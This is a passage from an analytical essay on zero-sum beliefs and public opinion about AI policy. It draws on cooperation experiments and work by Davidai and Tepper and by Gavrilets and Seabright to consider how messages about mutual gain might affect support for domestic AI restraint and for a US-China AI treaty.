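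Correcting people's beliefs about others helps cooperation only when people are less zero-sum than others assume. In *Nudging Cooperation in a Crowd Experiment*, players could earn the most by cooperating, but almost nobody did so in the first round. The researchers described the game to 81 people, who predicted that about 30% of players would cooperate and so underestimated how competitive players were. Telling them how players actually behaved would have made them more suspicious. For AI, no known survey has compared how zero-sum people are with how zero-sum others assume they are.

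A distrustful American who heard a correct message about the Chinese public could still reasonably object that the Chinese government would decide whether to keep a treaty.

### Messages about mutual gain

The players in that experiment cooperated more in the second round, after the researchers prompted them to consider whether competing was their best strategy. Playing a second time may explain part of the change. Similarly, Davidai and Tepper describe a working paper in which people became less likely to see trade as zero-sum after considering its long-term and indirect effects, such as the fact that money spent on imports often returns as foreign investment.

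Negotiation researchers have also found that people are less prone to zero-sum beliefs when they know they must explain their reasoning, and when more than two parties take part, because they have to think about each party's interests. An AI agreement among many countries might therefore provoke less zero-sum thinking than one between the United States and China, even if both agreements set the same limits.

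The evidence on immigration is weaker because it consists mostly of the link with economics training. Davidai and Tepper suggest that future research ask people to explain, step by step, how one group's gains would affect another.

Little is known about how long such changes last. Davidai and Tepper list the search for lasting, large-scale solutions among the topics still to study. The nearest evidence comes from the three-country experiment on automation by Battiston and colleagues, where the effects of politicians' statements on policy views had disappeared about two months later.

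Zero-sum beliefs may well return after people give them up, partly because, as Davidai and Tepper point out, they are easier to express than the alternatives. "Immigrants take Americans' jobs" is a short slogan, but the reply requires explaining wages, prices and investment. "Whoever wins AI wins" is also easier to say than to rebut. Gavrilets and Seabright (2025), in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, built a model in which accurate beliefs drive out inaccurate ones if people meet at random. If people mostly meet others who think as they do, or tend to conform, inaccurate beliefs can survive, and leaders can benefit from keeping like-minded followers together. This suggests that somebody persuaded by a message about mutual gain may soon change back if their friends see China as the enemy.

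Accurate messages can also fail to persuade. *If you rise, I fall* describes research in which white Americans thought university diversity policies hurt them even when the policies helped both white and non-white applicants, whereas Black Americans correctly saw that everyone gained. If people judge a policy by their relative advantage, citizens of the country that leads in AI may similarly see a treaty with a rival as a loss, even if both countries benefit.

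Politicians can use that reaction. *The Political Economy of Zero‐Sum Thinking* (2025) cites the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Trump campaigned against and then abandoned, although analyses suggested it would produce overall gains. An AI treaty would be just as vulnerable to a candidate who called it a victory for China.

### Could correcting the beliefs weaken support for restraint?

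A campaign against zero-sum thinking in general could weaken both people's reasons for opposing a treaty with China and their reasons for wanting AI slowed at home. The table gives the likely effect of four messages if people believe them. These are inferences, since nobody has tested the messages on AI policy.

| Message | Support for restraint at home | Support for a treaty with China |
|---|---|---|
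| AI will create jobs and raise wages | Lower | Little change, or slightly lower |
| Americans can prosper from AI even if China does too | Higher, because losing the lead matters less | Higher |
| The Chinese public is less zero-sum than Americans think | Little change | Higher |
| An AI accident in either country could harm both | Higher | Higher |

Only the message about jobs should clearly reduce support for restraint, so the objection applies mainly to campaigns that praise AI to calm people's fears. Support may also fall when researchers persuade people that a machine's autonomy does not reduce their own, which makes them more willing to use AI products.

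A message can also change one belief without the other. In the study of the 2024 election, zero-sum beliefs about the rich and the poor had almost no correlation with zero-sum beliefs about social groups. If beliefs about AI owners and about China are as separate, a message about China should not change a truck driver's worries about his employer.

A fall in support for restraint would not always be a mistake. Someone who wanted a pause only because of a false belief about jobs loses that reason when the belief is corrected, though the risk of accidents may still be a reason to want one. But if a translator really is losing income to software, telling her that everyone gains would mislead her, and she would be right to ignore it.

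The message about accidents can work even on people who still see the lead as zero-sum. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it works by raising *C*, and a moratorium can be stable even when the winner takes everything. But the message may not persuade people in practice, since only one of two similar warnings about war clearly changed opinions in the 2019 arms-race experiment. It would also fail with voters who think defeat by China would be as bad as an accident.
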